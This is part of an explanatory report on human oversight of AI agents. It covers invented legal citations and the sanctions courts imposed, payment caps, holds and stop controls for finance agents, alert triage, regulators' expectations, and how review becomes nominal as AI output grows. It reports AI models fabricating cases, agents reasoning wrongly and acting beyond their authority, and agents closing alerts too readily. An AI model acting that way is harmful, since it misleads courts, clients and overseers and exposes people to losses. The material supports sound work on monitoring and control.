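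The lawyers' score supports Slaw's point that human research is also unreliable. But the results may not represent the market, because the leading products were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. A lawyer using a tool that is 80 per cent accurate would still have to correct about one answer in five.

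Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks and looked up every case cited. About a quarter of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for the best GPT-4o release in 2024 but rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain two invented ones on average, and if the errors were independent, only about one brief in eight would contain none. The study tested the default free models rather than legal tools, and newer models have since replaced them. It also checked only whether the cases existed, so it understates the total number of bad citations.

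Evidence about agents that plan their own legal research is newer and harder to interpret. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 18 agents legal questions and search tools, and an AI judge looked for 27 kinds of error in everything the agents did. The judge found at least one error in between 89 and 99 per cent of runs.

That range doesn't show how often agents would fail in a law firm. The questions concerned Chinese law, and the researchers kept a closed question only if six other models had failed it on all four attempts. The judge also counted mistakes made along the way, even when the final answer was right. A lawyer may not mind that an agent misread a search result, unless the mistake made it overlook a case that supports the other side. The agents sometimes reached correct answers for the wrong reasons, so a lawyer should check the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

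### Errors that reached the courts

In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), two lawyers filed a document containing cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the court found bad faith partly because the lawyers had made false and misleading statements to it.

In England, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* involved five fictitious cases, which the claimant's solicitors called "minor citation errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the judge could not determine whether AI was responsible, but ordered the legal team to pay costs and referred them to their regulators. In June 2025 the High Court considered the case together with another involving false citations. It decided that the two lawyers should not face contempt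 proceedings, but New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports a warning that heads of chambers and partners in law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI.

Judges have missed false citations too. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors. It includes a Georgia criminal case from May 2026 in which a prosecutor and a judge both signed documents that relied on bad citations. The state's Supreme Court cancelled the trial court's order and sent the case back.

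The database is growing quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in December 2025. By October 2026, Demir counted 2,203, including 1,264 from that year. The other 939 were from earlier years, which is more than the database contained in December 2025, so some of the growth comes from finding older decisions. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for a statement it does not support, an error that checking only whether the authority exists would not have caught.

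Charlotin's total includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with some unconfirmed allegations. It can't be used as an error rate, because it leaves out false citations that no court discussed and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate. Many entries record a warning rather than a penalty. Courts usually did not establish which tool had produced the invented material. Of the 117 American entries for lawyers that do name a tool, Vaquill counts ChatGPT in about half and products sold to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40.

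People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count, and lawyers for 587. The two groups need different remedies. Lawyers have training, usually have access to a paid database, and may lose their licences. Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers often lack such access and may not know that AI can invent cases. They could look up a citation in a free database such as CourtListener, but few could judge whether the decision supports their argument or is still good law. Their signature therefore adds little expert review, and the opposing lawyer or the judge has to do the checking.

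### What lawyers must check

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The rule applies equally to a brief that an AI agent drafted.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing professional duties to generative AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists competence, confidentiality, communication with clients and candour towards the court among these duties. Under the opinion, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion also applies the duty to supervise, and Vaquill quotes its requirement that managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on permitted uses. A partner therefore cannot leave each junior lawyer to decide how much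 of an agent's work to read.

Some American judges require lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that they have checked the output. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a general certification rule but declined to adopt it. In 2026, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm as part of a sanction.

More jurisdictions are adopting or proposing rules on checking legal work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one American state's court rules that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty, according to Demir, and a Texas proposal would have signers state that their citations, quotations and descriptions of decisions are not fabricated. In July 2025, India's Kerala High Court barred district judges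 from using generative tools for legal reasoning or decisions, but allowed translation and administrative uses if someone verifies the results.

Much of this new wording focuses more on existence and accuracy than on currency and completeness, which older duties already cover. A certificate also doesn't show what the lawyer did, since a lawyer who only looked up 30 case names might sign the same sentence as one who read all 30 judgments. A record of who read each authority and which passage they relied on would be more informative, and would take little extra time for a lawyer who had done the reading.

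### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

In Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about *Mata* when it happened, recalls expecting the publicity to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. The 2026 figure is equivalent to about 465 a year, a little more than double the 2025 total, which was almost fifteen times the 2024 total. The slower growth could mean that sanctions are beginning to work, but recent decisions may also be missing from the database. It is impossible to tell whether the average user has become more careful without knowing how many lawyers use AI.

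*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) claims that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs more than checking. But Liu and colleagues quote judges who found that lighter sanctions had not deterred lawyers from filing unchecked work. Both could be right if most lawyers check, since the database records only those who do not.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) notes that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they had not known AI could invent information, or had thought the tool was like an ordinary legal database. Sanctions and publicity can correct these misunderstandings, but they do less about lack of time, which Liu and colleagues report as a reason lawyers now give for not checking.

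Fines alone are probably too small to persuade lawyers to check more than whether an authority exists. In the example of the 30 authorities, a lawyer who checks only existence avoids nine hours of work, worth 2,700 dollars at an assumed 300 dollars an hour. In Vaquill's count of American lawyers' cases, the median payment, where there was one, is 3,000 dollars. That would outweigh the saving only if courts caught the lawyer more than about nine times in ten. Suspension, lost clients and embarrassment may matter far more, but Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 entries.

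Personal experience may have more effect. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* also surveyed students, and those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. These ratings are self-reported, and careful people may notice more fabrications. But the result fits the finding from *Looks Fine to Me* that reviewers caught more defects after seeing which ones they had missed. A firm could try this in training by giving its lawyers a brief with known errors and then showing them which ones they missed.

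Courts would also be much more likely to catch invented cases if they automatically looked up every citation when someone filed a document. This would help people without lawyers too, if the system alerted them to the problem before a judge saw it. But some lawyers might treat a successful lookup as enough checking. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from 2025, lawyers deleted the invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that those cases supposedly supported. The court called it a cover-up, but an automatic lookup would have found nothing wrong with the corrected version.

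## Limits, alert queues and stop controls in finance

A lawyer can spend a day checking a brief before filing it, but a person supervising an agent that pays suppliers may have less time. If the agent makes 200 payments an hour, a person approving each one has 18 seconds to compare the payee, the amount and the invoice. A trading program can send thousands of orders in that time. People who supervise such agents therefore do much of their work beforehand, by setting limits, and then handle the exceptions.

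### Why approving every payment fails

Hurried approval matters more when a payment is hard to reverse. A customer can dispute a card payment and may get the money back, but instant bank transfers are much harder to undo. Payments through FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, are final once they settle, and banks in the euro area must deliver instant transfers within ten seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient may already have moved it. A firm can reduce this risk by letting its agent pay by card and leaving instant transfers to its staff.

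Financial firms have long delegated decisions without approving each one. In *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026), the former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, compares AI agents to portfolio managers. Menon pointed out that a family office doesn't approve every trade its outside manager makes, and asked why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. An agent probably needs tighter ones, because a portfolio manager has a career to lose and can make only so many trades in a day.

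An opinion article on Mondaq, a site for professional commentary, argues that it is now impossible to keep a human in the loop or maintain a kill switch in the settings that most need them, because people cannot follow what advanced agents do. This is a good argument against having people approve each step, but a weaker one against limits, since software can block a payment above $500 without anyone understanding why the agent proposed it.

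### Setting limits in advance

The first control is the *mandate*, which states what the agent may do and for whom. In a speech reported in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026), Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, said that an agent's instructions should specify its permitted actions and any limits and conditions. An agent with the customer's password can do whatever the password allows, and the bank may be unable to tell whether the agent is following instructions. A mandate might instead allow the agent to pay the electricity and water bills from one account, up to 300 dollars each, until December.

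Software can limit how much an AI agent pays, whom it pays and how often. A cap on the amount limits the damage from one payment. A list of approved payees stops the agent from sending money to the account number on a forged invoice, as long as only a person can add or change a payee. A rate cap limits how many times the agent can repeat a mistake before someone stops it.

Together these caps determine the firm's *exposure*, the most it can lose before the agent stops. If the agent can make *n* payments an hour of up to *c* dollars each, and *t* hours pass between the first wrong payment and the stop, the exposure is

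*n* × *c* × *t*.

An agent that makes 200 payments an hour, each capped at 500 dollars, can send at most ten payments, totaling 5,000 dollars, in the three minutes it takes to stop it. The actual loss will usually be smaller, because many payments will be below the cap and some will be correct.

The result depends on how the software applies the rate cap. If it only counts payments in each hour, a faulty agent could send all 200 in the first minute, so the software should also space them out. The three minutes must also include noticing the problem, which may take much longer than pressing a button.

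| Situation | Wrong payments possible | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops three minutes after the first wrong payment | 10 | $5,000 |
| The same, but the agent can send its hourly quota at once | 200 | $100,000 |
| Payments spaced out, but noticing the problem takes an hour | 210 | $105,000 |
| The same, with a total cap of $20,000 a day | 40 | $20,000 |

A firm can also set its limits by starting from the loss it can bear. If that is 20,000 dollars and the firm needs 63 minutes to notice and stop a fault, it must either lower the cap on each payment to about 95 dollars or limit total daily payments. The daily limit should apply to the whole account, because ten agents with separate limits have ten times the exposure of one.

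A payment can be within every limit and still be wrong. An agent that pays an approved supplier 400 dollars too much every day stays within all the limits in the table and loses 146,000 dollars in a year. Someone has to compare payments with invoices and deliveries to find that error.

### A second approver and a holding period

Payments above the cap go to a person, and many firms require a second approver for the largest. If each approver misses 40 per cent of wrong payments and their mistakes are independent, 16 per cent will get past both. But if both read the same summary written by the agent, the second may miss nearly everything the first missed, so the second approver should work from the original invoice or phone the supplier on a number the firm already had.

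In the Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, gives a large transfer to a new counterparty as an example that may need human judgement. He suggests weighing the effect on the customer, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. By those criteria, a modest payment to an account the firm has never used may deserve more attention than a large monthly payment to its landlord.

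A *holding period* delays a payment so that someone can still cancel it. If the firm takes 63 minutes to notice and stop a fault, a 30-minute hold limits its exposure to payments from the first 33 minutes, which is 110 payments totalling 55,000 dollars. A two-hour hold would in principle let the firm cancel every wrong payment.

Firms can hold first payments to a new payee, or payments that look unusual, because holding every payment would defeat the purpose of instant transfers. Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to delay a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. But a hold helps only if the firm uses the time to check the payment, such as by calling the customer or comparing the payment with the invoice.

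### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

An automatic halt stops the agent when something measurable goes wrong, such as two payments for one invoice or a sudden run of refused transactions. This removes the delay before a person notices. The halt should cut off the agent's access at the bank or payment gateway, so that it works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. It should also stop queued payments and any other agents that the first agent has given work to.

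The firm has to test the halt to know whether it takes three minutes. A test on a Tuesday morning with the engineers present is weak evidence of how long it would take on a Sunday night. Halting a payroll agent on a false alarm may leave staff without their wages. One solution is to block payments to new payees and payments of unusual amounts first, and to halt everything only if the problem continues.

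Caps that suit an ordinary day may also be too high during an attack. Pan asked a senior banker whether a bank could adjust an agent's mandate immediately when circumstances change. The banker called this a difficult question that needed more analysis. A simpler option would be a second, stricter set of limits, prepared in advance, that staff can switch on quickly.

Undoing an agent's work, or *rollback*, is easiest inside the firm's own systems. An accountant can reverse a wrong ledger entry, but recovering an outside payment usually requires the cooperation of another bank or the recipient. Similarly, Reid and colleagues say of agents generally that an organisation can act on every agent in a system if it governs them all, but loses some of that ability when its agents deal with other organisations' agents.

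When money cannot be recovered, someone else might compensate the user. Fortune (2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal by researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller organisations. It adapts financial protections such as insurance and escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides meet their obligations. Escrow can prevent some losses by delaying the release of money. Insurance only changes who pays, and insurers would probably want to see the agent's caps before setting a price.

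### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Unenforced limits led to large losses in finance well before language models existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the causes in a 2013 order.

Knight had installed new order-routing code, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. On that server, new orders activated a function that Knight no longer used. The function kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests, because Knight had earlier moved the code that counted completed shares. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

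Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the trading went wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no adequate procedure for such an incident, so staff diagnosed the fault while the system kept trading.

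No one could have approved four million trades in 45 minutes, which is about 1,500 a second. Knight had set a 2 million dollar limit on the account that collected the positions from these trades, but had not connected it to any control that would block orders. It ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about 3.15 billion dollars' worth it had not meant to sell. The positions grew by about 2.5 million dollars a second on average, so an enforced limit would probably have stopped the trading within seconds. Rollback helped little because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

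The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to enforce limits before each trade. Their systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these systems itself and review them regularly. Knight paid 12 million dollars in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. European rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, also require firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

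Knight's program was conventional software, so the case does not show how often AI agents will fail. It is relevant because a position limit can block an order before anyone understands it. An enforced limit would have worked equally well against a bad deployment, a typing error or a language model that misread an instruction.

### How payment protocols record a user's authority

When an agent buys something for a customer, the shop and the bank need evidence that the customer agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, records the customer's agreement in digitally signed mandates. In the version Google announced, a customer who is present signs a *cart mandate* that fixes the items and the price. A customer who will be absent signs an *intent mandate* with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A *payment mandate*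 shows the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

Suppose a customer wants two concert tickets for no more than 200 dollars. With a cart mandate, the customer approves the particular seats. An intent mandate lets the agent buy when tickets go on sale, but the agent could buy seats behind a pillar for 190 dollars, which may comply with the mandate and still disappoint the customer. The signature on a mandate makes later tampering detectable, but it doesn't prove that the agent understood what the customer wanted.

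The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced in the same month, takes a related approach. The agent can pass the shop a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. A stolen token can therefore cause a much smaller loss than stolen card details could.

*Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF but not adopted as a standard, points out that a valid token, an existing mandate and an approved agent do not establish that a particular payment may settle now. An agent other than the one approved might carry out the payment, or the bank might have flagged the destination account after the approval. The draft also notes that ordinary payment messages do not stop a second valid message that differs in one important field. The last check should therefore compare the actual payee, amount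 and agent with those approved, and mark the approval as used so that it cannot authorise a second payment.

MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol for the bank's side of this problem. According to Goh's report, it will give the bank information about the agent's identity, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, and its origins and reliability. The bank could then decide what to permit and provide a secure channel for the agent. A bank that can identify each agent can more easily enforce a mandate or cut off one agent without freezing the customer's whole account.

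### Triage of fraud and money-laundering alerts

Banks also use agents to examine payments that other people make. In the alert queue described earlier, a rule or statistical model might flag a customer for making several cash deposits just below the amount that banks must report. The agent gathers evidence, such as the customer's stated occupation and news reports, and proposes to close or escalate the alert, and an investigator then decides. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, agents are already used in money-laundering investigations and checks on new customers, where they may choose which sources to query and whether to escalate or approve a case.

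Fraud alerts can be more urgent than money-laundering alerts. A fraud alert may concern a payment that the bank is still holding, so a quick decision can save the money. Most money-laundering alerts concern transfers that have already gone through, and the investigator may have days or weeks. The bank must be careful about asking the customer for an explanation, because in many countries it is illegal to reveal that the bank has reported its suspicions. An agent working on these alerts should therefore not be able to message the customer by itself.

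A needless escalation wastes some of an investigator's time. A wrong closure may let the customer keep laundering money, expose the bank to a penalty, and make the next alert look less serious because the file shows that someone has already examined the account. If a needless escalation costs 50 dollars and a wrong closure costs 20,000 (both figures are invented), an alert is worth closing only if the chance that it is genuine is below about one in 400. This is the same kind of review threshold as the one for the clinic's prescriptions.

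Overall accuracy is a poor measure for an agent that reviews alerts, because most alerts turn out to be harmless. Suppose that 50 alerts in a thousand are genuine. An agent that closes all thousand is right 95 per cent of the time but misses every genuine case. A better agent closes 800, of which 10 are genuine. The bank needs to know both that only 1.25 per cent of this agent's closures are wrong and that it has closed a fifth of all the genuine cases.

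There appear to be few independent measurements of how much work agents in use save or how often they wrongly close alerts. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software against financial crime, claimed in 2025 that its agent for sanctions alerts removes most of the work of reviewing them. An agent can save work by closing alerts too readily, so this claim needs to be accompanied by a figure for wrong closures. Google's 2023 figures for its money-laundering model at HSBC covered both workload and detection, with over 60 per cent fewer alerts and two to four times as much suspicious activity found. However, those figures come from the seller and its customer, and they concern a prediction model that raises alerts rather than an agent that closes them.

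### Testing closed alerts

A bank can test an agent before use by giving it old alerts with known outcomes, including cases that investigators escalated and later reported to the authorities. The bank must give it only the information that was available at the time, because the test is too easy if the file already contains the investigator's report. Old cases also include only the laundering that the bank detected, so a good result does not prove that the agent would recognise a new method.

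Once the agent is in use, a second investigator can re-examine some closed alerts without seeing the agent's recommendation, because a fluent explanation of why a payment is harmless could persuade them too. The bank can also search its closed alerts whenever it receives new information, such as a police request, a fraud complaint or a report about a connected customer. A match is a reason to reopen the case and look for similar closures.

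When an agent closes an alert, it helps if the agent records the fact that explains the suspicious payment and links to the evidence. "Consistent with customer profile" gives a reviewer little to test, but a reviewer can check "Deposit matches the sale of the customer's house" against the sale contract. If the contract turns out to be forged, the bank can find every other alert that the agent closed on similar evidence.

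When a re-test finds a wrong closure, the remedy depends on what caused the error. If the agent could not see transactions at one branch, the bank should reopen every alert involving that branch. If the agent accepted a weak explanation, the bank may need to withdraw the agent's permission to close that type of alert. Correcting only the one file would leave the same mistake in many others.

### What supervisors expect

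#### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has produced some of the most detailed material on agents in finance. On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for checking each action before it takes effect. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components. The first matches the agent to a registry. The second is a rulebook that can combine the law, the firm's policies and the customer's mandate. The third compares the proposed action with those rules and selects one of four outcomes. The fourth keeps a record in which tampering is evident.

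For example, a company's treasury agent might propose to pay a supplier 40,000 dollars. The system could deny the payment if the supplier is not on the approved list, escalate it to a person if the amount exceeds the agent's limit, or execute it automatically. It could also let the payment go ahead but flag it for monitoring, which the framework calls "observe". The agent also submits its reasons and supporting evidence. As with the green ticks in the web-browsing study, a reviewer should not treat the agent's own evidence as independent confirmation.

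Fintech News Singapore reports two ways to install the framework. The agent can produce the required record before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's calls to other systems. A gateway seems safer for an existing agent because it does not rely on the agent to declare its next action, although it may record less about the agent's reasons. Use cases contributed by Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and several other firms suggest that the design is practical, but they are not a controlled test of how many losses it prevents.

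SAFR is voluntary, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. MAS's Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026, do set expectations for all financial institutions and cover all forms of AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that institutions must keep an inventory of their AI that records its approved uses and the people accountable for it. They must also consider how much autonomy a system has when they assess its risk.

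Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to meet MAS's expectations on governance and risk assessment, and a further year to meet those on controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* adds that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents. Singapore also published a national framework for agents in all sectors in January 2026. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), the framework recommends limiting agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data from the start, and defining the points at which a person must give approval.

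#### The United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, published observations on AI agents on 27 January 2026. It warned that agents may act without meaningful human validation or beyond their authority, and that their many steps can be hard to reconstruct. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider where to place a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. The publication creates no new requirements (FINRA, 2026), but existing rules still apply, so a broker that lets an agent send orders to an exchange must still enforce the limits in the market access rule.

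American banks have less specific guidance than before. Since 2011 they had relied on guidance called SR 11-7 to manage the risks of their models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it, along with a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Under this guidance, banks should use their general risk management to choose suitable controls for such systems.

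The guidance therefore fits alert triage awkwardly. It covers a statistical model that raises an alert but not the agent that proposes to close it, and a simple fixed rule may not count as a model either. The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank would be unwise to examine only the part of the process it covers, since a good alert does not help if the agent wrongly closes it.

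Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that existing model-risk frameworks assume fixed algorithms and one-time validation, which does not suit systems that keep changing. The criticism of one-time validation poorly fits the new American guidance, which recommends continued monitoring and comparing a model's outputs with later outcomes. Banks could voluntarily apply both practices to agents. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information on AI models, including agentic AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

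#### The United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) prefers to apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing separate ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026 the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance, including through agents that act for consumers. Relying on existing rules gives firms room to experiment, but a British bank has to work out for itself what payment caps and stopping times its general duties require.

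## When agents produce more than people can review

A payment cap can block a transfer without anyone reading it, but a person has to read the case to judge whether a draft prescription suits the patient or whether an agent's reason for closing an alert is true. When an agent works faster than its reviewers, they quickly run out of time to read each case.

### What five investigators can check

Suppose a bank has five investigators, each with 420 minutes a day to check alerts that an agent proposes to close. A proper check takes six minutes, so they can check 350 alerts a day. If the agent proposes to close 1,000 a day, the investigators can either check 35 per cent of them properly or give each one 2.1 minutes.

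If 2 per cent of the agent's proposals are wrong, the day's work contains 20 errors. How many get through depends on how the investigators spend their time:

| What the investigators check | Errors in those cases | Detection rate | Errors that get through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 350 cases, properly | 7 | 80% | 14.4 |
| The 350 riskiest cases, properly | 16 | 80% | 7.2 |
| All 1,000 cases, in 2.1 minutes each | 20 | 50% | 10 |
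| All 1,000 cases, properly (with more staff) | 20 | 80% | 4 |

The detection rates are illustrative, as is the assumption that the riskiest 350 cases contain 80 per cent of the errors, and the ranking depends on them. Hurrying through every case catches more errors than checking a random 350 if the hurried detection rate is above 28 per cent, but more than checking the riskiest 350 only if it is above 64 per cent. A bank whose risk score is poor at identifying errors might therefore do better to hurry, although hurried investigators may also reject more correct proposals, which the table does not include.

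With random checking, the investigators catch 5.6 errors a day however much the agent produces. If output doubles to 2,000 cases, the number of errors they miss rises from 14.4 to 34.4, but a manager who tracks only the number of errors found would not notice the increase.

### Why queues form before capacity runs out

Cases can wait a long time even when there are enough reviewers on average. Suppose one investigator works alone, cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before a check begins is

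*u* / (1 − *u*)

times the average length of a check, where *u* is the share of the investigator's time that the cases take up. An investigator who can check 70 cases a day and receives 60 is busy about 86 per cent of the time. The average wait is then six review times, or 36 minutes. At 95 per cent it is 19 review times, or nearly two hours, so six or seven more cases a day have tripled the wait.

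Cases wait because they arrive unevenly. An investigator can't use idle minutes in the morning to review cases that arrive in the afternoon, and a busier day leaves fewer spare minutes to clear a backlog. If five investigators share one list, waits are much shorter because a slow case holds up only one of them, but waits still rise steeply with workload, from about 6 minutes when the investigators are busy 86 per cent of the time to about 21 minutes at 95 per cent. Agents can also deliver many cases at once. If one drafts 300 cases overnight, the five investigators will not open the last of them until about six hours into the day.

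When cases arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog keeps growing. If the bank receives 1,000 new cases a day and its reviewers can check 350, then 3,250 cases are waiting after a five-day week, more than nine days' work. The bank then has to let cases wait, release some without review, or have people approve them faster. Faster approval can become *nominal review*, which the organisation records as done but which is too quick or shallow to change outcomes.

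### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. A computer system called PXDX flagged claims where a test might not be acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors could sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said, "We literally click and submit," and that 50 denials took ten seconds.

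At that average, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At six minutes each, they would have taken 30,000 hours, the work of more than 100 full-time doctors over the two months.

Cigna disputes this description of its system, according to WHA (2023), a hospital association. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding. If the doctors only had to confirm that two codes did not match, they may not have needed long, but then their signatures are no evidence that a doctor had considered whether the patient needed the test. Two members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California, alleging that it had broken a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

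It is unclear how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter to Cigna that cited a reversal rate of about 80 per cent for appealed denials of prior authorisation (approval before treatment). That figure doesn't come from PXDX claims, and patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. Most errors may never be found, because the insurer has no reason to recheck a claim when the patient pays the bill without appealing.

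The PXDX case shows that an insurer can keep a required signature in place with almost no review behind it. It is not good evidence that overload makes careful reviewers careless, because ProPublica describes a system built to let doctors deny claims without opening the file. PXDX was also an older algorithm rather than an AI agent.

### A software company that doubled its output

The best measurements of how ordinary review changes as output grows come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records of 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect.

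The company reached the target after ten months. The number of reviewers grew too, but not nearly as fast as the number of pull requests:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests (relative to early 2025) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (relative to early 2025) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
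| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read these changes carefully and found nothing to say. The loss of coverage is clearer, because the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. The total number of pull requests tripled, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold.

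The researchers found no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The researchers warn that these measures miss many defects and problems that take longer to appear. They also describe the company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, as a near-best case.

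The flat reversal rate should give a hospital only limited reassurance, because medical errors are often harder to undo than bad code. The change in reviewers' behaviour is more relevant. Human review shrank without anyone needing to decide to abandon it, because the company had set a target for output and measured its success by the number of merged pull requests, whether or not anyone had read them.

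### What human review costs

Cutting review also becomes a tempting way to save money. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of an agent that does a customer-service task in banking. Most of the rest pays for use of the model.

An opinion article in The Business Times states the estimate more firmly than the original does, presenting it as something McKinsey found for a banking customer-service agent. The original describes a generic task, says model costs "frequently" make up the share it gives, and names no bank, sample or method. The percentages also exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. The figures are best treated as a consultancy's rough estimate.

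If the estimate is roughly right, halving the number of reviews would cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the price of the model would cut them by only about an eighth. Higher volume also spreads fixed costs over more cases. In one of McKinsey's examples, using an agent to take on 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling that volume raises the cost to only $15,000 to $20,000. The time needed for careful review, however, doubles when the number of reviews doubles.

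Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, argues that better AI can weaken the incentive to pay for vigilance, and that organisations may overpay for supervision or lose it without noticing. Cutting review is reasonable if errors have become rare enough, but a bank cannot tell this from a fall in the number of errors its reviewers find, because tired reviewers also find fewer.

### Whether growth makes review nominal

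Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, argues that human review cannot keep up with generative AI. People remain legally responsible for its output, but economic pressure keeps pushing the volume past what they can check in a day. Review then becomes a formality, and reviewers take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

A later paper by the same author, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), restates the argument with more conditions. If *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time needed to review each one properly and *C* the reviewers' available time, then real review is possible only while

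*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

The five investigators have 2,100 minutes and would need 6,000. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows only by a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity, however much slack there was at the start. With constant capacity, this takes

ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*)

years, where *s* is capacity divided by load at the start and *g* is the yearly growth rate. A team with twice the capacity it needs and 30 per cent growth runs out in 2.6 years. Doubling the team again buys only another 2.6 years, while halving the growth rate to 15 per cent extends the original 2.6 years to about five. Naito concludes that institutions need to limit what enters review, because hiring alone only postpones the problem.

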